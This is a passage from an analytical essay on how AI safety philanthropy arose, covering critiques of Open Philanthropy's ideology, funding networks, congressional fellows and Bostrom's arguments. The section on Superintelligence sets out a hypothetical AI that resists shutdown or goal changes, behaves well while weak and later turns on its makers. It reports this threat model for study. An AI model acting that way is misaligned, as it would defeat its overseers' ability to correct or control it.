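An ideology could narrow a funder's choices even if no one favoured their friends. Cremer and Kemp (2021) made this case from inside the field in *Democratising Risk*. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They call the outlook on which the study of existential risk was founded the "techno-utopian approach", and trace it mainly to Bostrom.

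The approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in people becoming, or giving way to, beings with longer and richer lives than ours. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, and give people who may never exist the same weight as people alive now. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, we should do whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

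Together these beliefs make the potential value of the future enormous. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could run 10<sup>58</sup> happy simulated lives. By that arithmetic, a tiny cut in the chance of extinction is worth more than saving millions of people today, and a wrong that leaves humanity's distant prospects intact, such as a biased hiring program, hardly counts. Bostrom also classes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, so if humanity lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major new technology, it could still fall into the same category as a species that died in a nuclear war.

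Cremer and Kemp argue that few people believe all this. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp think a field that speaks for all humanity should not rely entirely on one rare outlook when nobody knows which moral theory is right, though they don't claim that unpopular views must be false. In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

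They connect the outlook to money through Open Philanthropy, which by December 2021 had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and over $14 million to FHI. They also think Karnofsky's "most important century" essays strongly echo the approach. But he wrote them in 2021, about six years after he accepted that the alignment problem was real, and in 2011 he had rejected this sort of arithmetic. Open Philanthropy also kept funding malaria nets and farm animal welfare, which someone who took the arithmetic of the far future literally would have dropped.

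The ideology probably mattered more after Open Philanthropy had chosen AI as a cause, when it had to decide whose account of the danger to fund. Campos and Schiff find that AI safety philanthropy is unusually focused on technical rather than social problems. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, treats Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety as evidence that stories about extinction influence where resources go, in its report *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). But such totals are weak evidence about motives, because anyone who feared a loss of control over AI would spend money on preventing it, wherever the fear came from.

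The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The less familiar of these movements look forward to overcoming human limits through technology, the arrival of superintelligence or spreading through space. Torres explained at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the label began as a practical solution, because discussing the overlapping ideologies one by one had become unmanageable.

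Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper by Gebru and Torres, who argue that these movements descend through transhumanism from early twentieth-century eugenics. They say the movements share members, a preoccupation with IQ and a belief that the future holds either utopia or doom. They also say that billionaires, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Thiel and Musk, have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements. In their view, this money has helped to drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any intellectual task. They argue that talk of safety lets the companies in the race present themselves as protectors of humanity while escaping blame for harm they are already causing. Gebru and Torres would rather see engineers build systems with a defined purpose that people can test.

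The OpenAI grant fits this argument well, because a funder that feared advanced AI gave its largest early AI grant to an organisation trying to build it. The genealogy is less helpful, because even if transhumanism has the ancestry that Gebru and Torres describe, an idea's origins can't explain why a funder chose one applicant over another. The bundle is also broad enough to include both the investor Marc Andreessen, a vocal opponent of AI safety regulation, and Moskovitz, who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety. If the same ideology can lead to both positions, it doesn't predict what a believer will fund.

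Another reply is that every funder with a cause favours applicants who believe in it, as an animal charity favours people who care about animals. That is fair, but Cremer and Kemp's complaint is about a field where a few donors paid for much of the work, so scholars who rejected the donors' premises had few other places to apply.

### Fear of the funders

In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described the paper's path to publication. She and Kemp published the 28th version, after more than 20 people had reviewed the paper. Some reviewers were generous. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. They told the pair privately that criticising central figures could lose people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

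Funders replied publicly in the comments below the post. William MacAskill offered to pay for critical work on effective altruism and longtermism. Another grantmaker wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his funding decisions, and a third wrote that whoever had warned the pair "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Several readers thought the paper was poor. One complained that it tried to cover too much and often claimed there was a case against the techno-utopian approach without making that case.

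Cremer does not describe any funder punishing a critic. But if senior researchers believe that a funder might, they can discourage their juniors from writing critical papers, even if no funder ever punishes anyone. Cremer's account is some evidence that dependence on a few donors changed what people did, but it is one side's account of a single case, and it does not name the reviewers.

### Grantmakers trained inside the movement

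The charge of inexperience comes largely from effective altruists themselves. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum went through the online profiles of the AI safety staff at five institutional donors, including Open Philanthropy. A few had worked for ordinary charities, one as a chief fundraiser for a decade. The critic found nobody who had made grants for a conventional foundation. A typical career went from AI safety research to running a small effective altruist organisation and then to grantmaking.

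Before running an advocacy group that relied on AI safety donors, this critic spent five years refereeing public grants for homelessness services. The referees used a written scoring sheet, on which an applicant could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised, up to three for getting its clients health insurance and up to two for helping them raise their incomes. Where something couldn't be measured in numbers, the referees averaged scores from several independent judges. Everyone could see the results, and a judge who wanted to help a friend would have had to lie in writing. According to the critic, the AI safety donors had no such criteria for most of their AI policy grants.

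One defence is that a new field has hardly any outside experts, as Karnofsky concluded about AI risk. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an essay published soon after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, supports him on this point. The AI professor David Krueger recalls that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and public agencies are still reluctant to fund it. A donor who had waited for a respectable outsider to take up the subject might have waited many years.

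The defence explains why the advisers on AI were insiders, but not the lack of experienced grantmakers, who are not scarce and could have learned about AI from those advisers. But that lack may have little to do with AI safety. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld came to philanthropy from a hedge fund and built GiveWell partly because they were dissatisfied with how charities and foundations worked. Their distance from conventional foundations dates from 2007, well before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant. The critic's survey also describes staff employed after 2023, so it can't show who judged applications in 2016.

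Scoring sheets also have limits, because nobody can measure how much a policy paper reduced the chance of a disaster in the way they can count homes. The critic concedes that AI policy offers almost no feedback of this kind. A sheet that gave points for citations or meetings with officials might simply reward groups that are good at collecting them. Hits-based giving also relies on individual judgement. Even so, a written list of reasons would have let outsiders see afterwards whether Open Philanthropy applied the same standards to friends as to strangers.

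Transformer reported direct evidence that acquaintance affects selection, although in hiring rather than funding. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently assessed applicants for his own team, told the magazine that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Krueger once asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, and one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

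Transformer also lists personal ties much like those of 2017, such as Christiano's marriage to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The magazine points out that academics often marry each other too, and that people who work in a small field for years naturally become friends. Its sources thought that people generally handled these tensions in good faith. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so in this case at least, a grantee was willing to criticise its funder's circle.

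### Fellows in Washington

The charge of undue political influence concerns events after 2017, when Open Philanthropy had much more money to spend. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had in effect created the institute in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. American law allows non-profits to pay such salaries.

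Open Philanthropy also funded the think tanks that advised the same politicians. It gave Georgetown's CSET $42 million in 2021, on top of the centre's founding grant. In the spring of 2023 it gave RAND, a large research institute, more than $15 million to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET. That September, Matheny became a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic.

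Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley and one of the critics Politico cited, feared that the emphasis on extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. She also thought that a proposal to require a government licence for advanced AI work would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Another critic, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, objected on principle to fellows working on questions in which their funder had an interest.

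Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. Levine also said that many of Open Philanthropy's policy grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. Both men pointed out that other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows in Congress.

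People in the network disagreed about licensing, which weakens the claim that they were coordinating to protect Anthropic. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff in April 2023 and asked the recipients of a later email to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the document was unfinished. Two months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners".

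Politico showed that the fellows were present, but not that any of them had changed a bill. Several senators' offices said that senior staff supervised the fellows or that the senators made their own decisions. Matheny's words are better evidence of influence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action expected from the White House the following week. But heads of think tanks have an incentive to claim such successes, and think tanks exist to advise governments. The influence would be undue if its source were hidden or if the donors stood to profit. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought that routing the money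 through Horizon obscured its source.

Both sides agreed that the fellows had filled a gap, because Congress had very few staff who understood the technology. Raji complained that the groups concerned with present harms had far less money and organisation. This disparity probably shows the donor's power more clearly than any single conflict of interest, since a rival network could have supplied fellows just as easily if a donor had paid for it.

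Some effective altruists were also uneasy, for almost the opposite reason. In a forum discussion of the *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore, who wrote that many effective altruist institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development because these could jeopardise their influence. If she is right, close relations with AI companies did change funding decisions, and the applicants who lost out shared the funders' fears.

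A less suspicious explanation is that grantmakers thought quiet work was more effective than public campaigns. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, and that public argument was only a small part of what was needed. He also complained of growing misconceptions among rationalists and effective altruists about what Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team would fund and why. A grantmaker with his view would turn down most public campaigns even if he had never met anyone at an AI company. But Muehlhauser had sat on Anthropic's board, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that shaped his opinion.

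## The case that the arguments and progress in AI did the work

The people who first decided that AI risk deserved money might have done so without their friends' influence. They may have been convinced by a good argument, or by seeing computers do things that experts had expected to take much longer. If the argument was enough, it would have persuaded any open-minded donor who read it carefully, and if the progress was enough, a donor could have reached the same view by following the news.

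### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in mid-2014. It became a New York Times bestseller, and Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom*. *The Superintelligent Will*, a 2012 journal article by Bostrom, had already set out the two ideas that the argument mostly relies on.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi. He thinks such a goal would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

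Bostrom argues that a machine that clever might still not see that counting sand is pointless, because seeing this may take something besides intelligence in his sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. We may call him irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there may be moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, and a machine might plan superbly without grasping them.

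Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. More computers would let the pi machine calculate more digits. Switching it off or giving it a better goal would mean fewer digits, so it would have a reason to stop its engineers from doing either, even if it felt no anger or fear of death.

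A modest goal doesn't obviously help. Suppose the machine has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the machine and it has nothing more useful to do, it has no reason to stop.

The mistake becomes irreversible if such a machine also becomes very powerful. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reconstructs Bostrom's case for catastrophe from three theses. Two are described above, and the third is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive lead over every rival. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map for a university seminar, has a similar premise, that the machine could bring any resource on earth, including people, under its control.

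While the machine is weak, it does best by cooperating, because engineers who are happy with it will not change its goal. They can therefore learn little from its good behaviour in tests. If it later reaches a position where destroying humanity would yield more digits of pi, its behaviour would, in Bostrom's words, "instantly take a sinister turn", and by then nobody could correct it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what is possible to what is likely. The orthogonality thesis covers every possible mind, but engineers will build only a few of them and will try to choose well. Bostrom himself says the thesis does not mean it is easy in practice to give a machine any goal. His reasoning about resources is also weaker if expansion uses a lot of them or if the machine has competitors of similar strength. The conclusion that catastrophe is a plausible default also depends on a single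 system pulling far ahead of the others and on its makers getting its goal wrong beforehand.

These gaps matter less to a donor than to a philosopher, because a donor who practises hits-based giving needs only to think that the argument may be right and that hardly anyone is working on the problem. The book also laid out the whole argument step by step, so strangers no longer needed a friend like Shulman to explain it to them.

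### Versions from before the network

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had seen much of this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had written it. Wiener concluded that machines could exceed some of their designers' limitations and so become both effective and dangerous.

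He saw two dangers. A machine might work so fast that people would not understand what it was doing until it had finished. It would also follow its instructions literally, whatever its owner had meant. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points even if its own country did not survive. He wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

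Most of Wiener's examples don't include the idea that a machine would have reasons to resist correction. In his example of the sorcerer's apprentice, the broom keeps fetching water because the boy doesn't know how to stop it, and the broom does nothing to prevent him from finding out. Wiener comes closer in a passage on slavery, where he says complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together.

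I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, supplied the idea of runaway growth in a paper he wrote in 1965 (Good 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

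The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk from AI in a 2004 book on catastrophes. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI staff later judged his analysis to be independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though consistent with most of their basic points. Posner worried that machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a stupider species. Bostrom argued that a machine could be dangerous without self-awareness or resentment, which is probably the circle's most useful addition to the older worry.

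Members of the circle sometimes noticed the precursors late. In 2013 Jonah Sinick wrote a LessWrong post about Norbert Wiener's 1960 article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" and was struck by how much of it overlapped with the site's discussions of AI risk. Several people could therefore reach the central worry without knowing one another, which supports the view that the argument persuades on its merits.

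But Wiener published in *Science*, one of the world's most widely read journals, and the chronology lists no organisation devoted to the problem until the Singularity Institute opened forty years later. A sound, prominently published argument was evidently not enough to attract money. Wiener's readers may have lacked an advocate, a clearer version of the argument, or a machine alarming enough to make them care.

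### Converts with reputations of their own

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the best example of someone the argument seems to have won over. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. Its third edition, in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. So Russell knew the circle's writings by 2009, almost five years before *Superintelligence*, when he had no post in any of the circle's organisations.

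Stuart Russell's ties to the network came after he became concerned about AI risk. He signed an open letter on AI research priorities in January 2015 and sat on a panel with Musk, Bostrom and Dewey at an effective altruist conference that August. In August 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. This order suggests that neither friendship nor money converted him. He may not have owed the idea to Yudkowsky either, since in 2016 he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe traced the problem back to Wiener, but his textbook's citation of Yudkowsky shows that he was reading his work.

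Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, is weaker evidence. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and few people were better qualified to judge the argument. But he had won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute before he started the company. He may have already agreed with the institute by then, so it's hard to know whether it persuaded him.

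Several famous people endorsed the concern about AI soon after the book came out. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014, and Stephen Hawking warned in December that it could end the human race. Gates voiced concern in January 2015 and Altman in February. Musk had been in touch with DeepMind's founders for about two years, and Hawking had written a newspaper article on the risk with Russell earlier in 2014. Gates had no obvious tie of this kind, so he comes closest to being a reader whom the argument reached without the help of personal contacts.

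Most AI researchers were harder to persuade. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought some of them together with people who worried about AI, at a conference in Puerto Rico. According to *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about the meeting, the two camps had mostly not talked to each other, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. Hassabis, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, all attended. Nate Soares of MIRI later called it the turning point at which top academics began to focus on AI risk. The book had been on sale for months by then, but it took a meeting to get the researchers talking, and Tallinn had helped to found the institute that organised it.

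Many remained unpersuaded. In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published a survey of his colleagues to show that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat. Russell and Dafoe replied that Bostrom had never relied on superintelligence being close, and that what mattered in his book was "its clear explanation of why superintelligent AI may have arbitrarily negative consequences". A survey about when superintelligence will arrive can't refute that explanation, though it can make the problem look less urgent to a donor. Dafoe, too, later acquired ties to the network. In 2017 Open Philanthropy funded his research at Yale, and he became co-director with Bostrom of a programme on AI governance at FHI.

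Some critics doubted that anyone was weighing the arguments. One told The New Yorker for *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, its profile of Bostrom, that the debate was really about religion. According to the profile, each side appeared in caricature because the two argued on blogs and in the popular press.

Knowing the people who made the argument didn't guarantee agreement with it either. Ben Goertzel had been the Singularity Institute's director of research and knew both the people and the argument well. He still went on trying to build a general AI, and in *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas, he treated the danger as one possibility among several (Goertzel, 2015).

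### Three advances in AI

In 2010 few people were interested in AI. After half a century of research, the field had produced nothing close to a human brain, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI companies. It was sensible for donors then not to worry about superintelligent machines, but three events in the next six years made that attitude harder to defend.

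In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition. Each program had five guesses to identify what was in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The network got 15.3% of the pictures wrong, against 26.2% for the next best entry. It had learned from more than a million labelled examples, which suggested that more data and computing power would bring further gains without a new theory for each task.

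Companies drew the same conclusion. Metz and colleagues report that Hinton put himself and his two students up for auction, and that Google won with a bid of $44 million. The three had no product. A donor who wondered whether anybody serious expected powerful AI could now see how much Google, Microsoft and Baidu would pay for a share in it.

The result also changed what a donor could fund. Earlier safety researchers had to reason about idealised machines, and only a handful of people could judge the quality of their work. Learning systems gave researchers something to experiment on. In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems about such systems. A grantmaker could ask any good machine-learning professor whether a proposal to work on problems like these was sensible.

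Google announced in January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind, and Metz and colleagues put the price at $650 million. The founders had insisted that no one use their technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any general AI they built. Facebook offered them more money but would not accept the conditions. The founders may also have preferred Google for other reasons, but they had bargained over the risk when they could have earned more by ignoring it, and a donor could take that more seriously than a philosopher's warning. The board first met in August 2015, at Musk's rocket company.

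DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, and 200 million people watched. Most researchers had thought such a win was ten years away. Their mistake gave donors less reason to feel safe when the same experts said superintelligence was far off. The match was evidence about how soon powerful AI might come, but it had little bearing on whether people could control it, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo had no opportunity to resist its makers.

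The Open Philanthropy grants for AI work listed in *Timeline of AI safety* rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to about $6.6 million in 2016 and about $40 million in 2017, with three-quarters of the 2017 total going to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy published its report on AI risk as a possible cause in August 2015, seven months before the AlphaGo match, and Musk had already pledged $10 million for safety research. AlphaGo may have increased the budgets, but it can't have prompted the report or the pledge.

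Progress could also drive a donor away. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Thiel backed the company in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, but by late 2012 he would invest no more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. His gifts to AI safety appear to have stopped after 2015. Effective altruists look for neglected causes, but they stayed interested in AI safety as AI became mainstream, presumably because companies were paying for more powerful AI and spending little on keeping it safe, so each advance left the safety work more neglected.

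### The network's part in both

Members of the network contributed to the book and to some of the progress, which is a difficulty for both explanations. The New York Times history credits Yudkowsky with introducing Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had been preparing for a year to talk to Thiel, and did so at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel and his fund became DeepMind's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million.

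About two years later Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund. Musk told him that he meant to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed and destroyed humanity there too. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind. He lost his influence over the company when Google bought it. He also quarrelled with Google's Larry Page over whether machines should replace people, and he helped to found OpenAI at the end of 2015. This series of events connects one introduction by Yudkowsky to the laboratory that received Open Philanthropy's largest early AI grant.

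The chain from the introduction to OpenAI has at least four links, though: Thiel's investment, DeepMind's success, Musk's alarm and Musk's decision to start a rival. If each had, generously, a 70% chance of depending on the one before, the chance that OpenAI's existence depended on the introduction would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The 70% is only an illustration, but any plausible figure shrinks quickly when multiplied this way. Hassabis might have found another investor, and Altman was writing about the danger of AI before OpenAI existed.

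The circle played no part in Hinton's result, the most important of the three advances. Google had started its own neural-network team, Google Brain, in 2011. The boom in machine learning would almost certainly have happened without Yudkowsky or Thiel. The circle's contribution was probably narrower, in that some of the people leading the boom had already heard the case for worrying about it.

The circle played a much larger part in the book. Campos and Schiff describe more than a decade of exchanges between Bostrom and members of MIRI on mailing lists, and say that he drew largely on ideas from MIRI and FHI. In the 2012 article, Bostrom thanks Muehlhauser and Ord for comments and cites papers by Dewey and Shulman, so four of the nine people on the roster contributed to it in some way. But he had already raised the central worry in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom,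 2006), which first appeared in 2003, before FHI or GiveWell existed. He warned there that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, and that its designers must therefore give it motives friendly to people.

Writing a persuasive argument is a different kind of influence from knowing the right people. If a donor read *Superintelligence* on a plane and was convinced, the network supplied the argument, but its friendships played no part. The claim about bridging people is harder to establish because it requires showing that funding would have been different without them.

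### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Who should take up the worry | When funding should rise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Careful readers, whether or not they know anyone in the circle | After clear statements of the case, such as the 2014 book | Readers agree, but only those with personal ties pay |
| Progress in AI | Anyone who follows the technology | Soon after 2012, 2014 and 2016, among many unconnected funders | Funders commit before the advances, or ignore them |
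| Network | People whom its members meet, advise or work for | After people change jobs or gain a donor's trust | Strangers fund the same work at the same time |

Russell's and Gates's beliefs fit the first prediction, but the funding record supports it less well. The chronology lists Musk and Open Philanthropy, but not Gates, as the key funders from 2013. Like Thiel and Tallinn before them, Musk and Open Philanthropy had dealings with the circle or with DeepMind's founders before they gave.

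Progress in AI should also have affected people outside the network, and to some extent it did. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence began in the autumn of 2014. In the autumn of 2016, technology companies announced the Partnership on AI, and the White House published two reports on AI. But these efforts dealt with AI's effects on society in general, and extinction was at most a small part of their work. Progress seems to better explain why so many people began to think about AI in those years than why some of them feared losing control of it.

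The most specific prediction of the network view is that money should follow particular people as they move. Dewey joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, and its grants grew sharply in the next two years. But the same growth would be expected if the funder were responding to Bostrom's book or the AlphaGo match. The book, the sale of DeepMind, Dewey's appointment and the match all fall between January 2014 and March 2016, so their effects can't be separated using a single funder's annual totals.

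Comparing funders might help separate the influence of the arguments from that of the network. Gates and Moskovitz both made fortunes in software and gave large sums through foundations with professional staff. Both could follow the same news and read the same book, which Gates publicly recommended. Yet Moskovitz's foundation became the field's largest donor. The obvious difference is that his advisers had known members of the network since 2007. But this compares only two men, and Gates already had a vast health programme, which left less room for a new cause, while Moskovitz and Tuna were still choosing theirs.

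## Good Ventures, GiveWell and the power of a donor's advisers

Moskovitz's foundation, rather than Gates's, became the largest donor to AI safety. If the advisers were the reason, a few people at GiveWell had great power over how someone else's fortune was spent. But Moskovitz and Tuna might have reached the same causes with any capable staff, in which case the advisers mostly handled administration. Which is true depends on how the couple picked their advisers and how much they let them decide.

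### How the couple found GiveWell

Moskovitz was busy running Asana, so Tuna took on most of the giving and left her job as a Wall Street Journal reporter to work on it full-time. According to Cha's (2014) Washington Post profile, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, people in Silicon Valley mostly advised her to pick a cause she cared about. They pointed to Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, who had given $100 million to Newark's schools, and to Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who has a gene that raises his risk of Parkinson's disease and had given $150 million for work on it. Tuna thought that donors who just followed their passions were missing chances to do more good.

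Tuna first heard of GiveWell in *The Life You Can Save*, in which the philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries can help the very poor at little cost to themselves. She and Moskovitz then met Karnofsky through a mutual friend. In *Our Story*, a letter on their foundation's website, Moskovitz and Tuna call an early conversation with him a turning point. He told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability and that adding iodine to salt easily prevents it. They wondered how many other such problems there were.

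Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011 and spent about a year talking to philanthropists, charities and professional advisers. According to Karnofsky, she concluded that GiveWell came closest to her foundation's values, and that its research was at least as good as any foundation's she had seen. He was announcing a partnership with her at the time, which gave him an interest in reporting her praise, but the couple's own account is similar.

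The couple chose a method and a person they trusted, and the AI grants followed years later. AI risk can't have been what attracted them. GiveWell had already declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky had published his critique of it a month before he announced the partnership. A donor who already wanted to fund work on AI would hardly have gone to him.

The donors did have some leanings of their own. Cha reports that one of their early ideas was to protect the Earth from asteroids. Tuna said they wanted to include "anything that could seriously derail humanity's progress". This concern probably made them easier to interest in AI than donors who started with a cause like Newark's schools.

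### GiveWell Labs becomes Open Philanthropy

On 8 September 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) introduced a new branch of GiveWell's research. Until then, GiveWell had searched only in fields it had named in advance, for charities that could use almost any amount of money well. GiveWell Labs would consider any cause, and individual projects as well as organisations. Karnofsky gave it about a quarter of GiveWell's research time. Donors promised at least $1 million before the staff had found anything to fund.

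Under the 2012 partnership, GiveWell and Good Ventures shared one list of priorities and divided the work between them. If an applicant approached Tuna about an area that GiveWell was handling, she would pass the request to GiveWell instead of judging it herself, so even applicants who knew the donors had to convince GiveWell's staff.

In August 2014 the partners renamed the project. GiveWell explained that they wanted a name that belonged to neither organisation, and that the work was becoming extremely different from finding proven charities for the global poor. The legal separation took effect on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that most staff by then worked on only one of the two projects, and that he did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. The new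 organisation was a limited liability company, which left it free to recommend investments and perhaps political contributions. Its board had five members: Moskovitz, Tuna, Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger, a senior staff member.

### How the staff compared causes

In 2011 Tuna started a list of causes in an online document. It grew to hundreds of entries, including malaria, marijuana policy, nuclear security and the arts. By late 2014, Cha writes, four full-time researchers, including Tuna and Karnofsky, were working through it. They began with a "shallow" investigation, which meant calling a few experts and reading a few good papers.

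The researchers judged each cause on its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Tractability is the chance that anybody could solve it. Neglectedness is how few capable people and funders already work on it, on the theory that an extra dollar does more where there are few others. If a cause passed, the researchers might spend months studying it and talk to as many as 50 people in the field.

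The team quickly ruled out asteroids as a funding priority. It put the chance of an impact that would cause extinction at 1 in 100 million, and of a lesser global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000. NASA was already tracking the large asteroids, so the team concluded that NASA was handling the problem well enough.

AI is much harder to assess this way. Astronomers can count asteroids, but there are no past AI takeovers to count, and in 2014 experts disagreed about whether there was a danger at all. A researcher could quickly find out that few people worked on AI safety, but that alone didn't show that the problem was real. The importance score depended on the researcher's own opinion of the argument that AI was dangerous, and therefore partly on who had explained it to them.

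Once a cause was on the list, individual grants still had to compete for money. GiveWell's working benchmark was that a grant should look significantly better than giving cash directly to the poorest people possible, though it planned to apply a more forgiving standard to early grants in a new area. Applying the benchmark to AI safety also required judgement, because nobody could measure what a paper did for the survival of humanity the way economists can measure what cash does for a poor family.

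### How one person's belief becomes a grant

In April 2016 Open Philanthropy published its fullest explanation of hits-based giving, written by Karnofsky. He compares two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he treats them as equally good. He is willing to fund work that is more than 90% likely to fail.

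The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on the 10%. Suppose a colleague thinks the second grant has only a 1% chance of success. By that estimate it prevents 50 deaths on average, and the certain grant is ten times better. The two colleagues could look at a trial if they were judging a malaria programme, but they can only argue about a bet on an unproven idea, so whoever's estimate prevails in effect decides where the money goes.

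Open Philanthropy also gave up most of the usual checks on such estimates. It did not require strong evidence, because good evidence usually exists only where others have already spent money. It did not defer to experts either. Karnofsky thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed with a position, but when experts disagreed with each other he wanted to be free to choose which ones to side with. This freedom was decisive for AI risk, because a funder that followed most AI researchers in 2015 would probably have done nothing about it.

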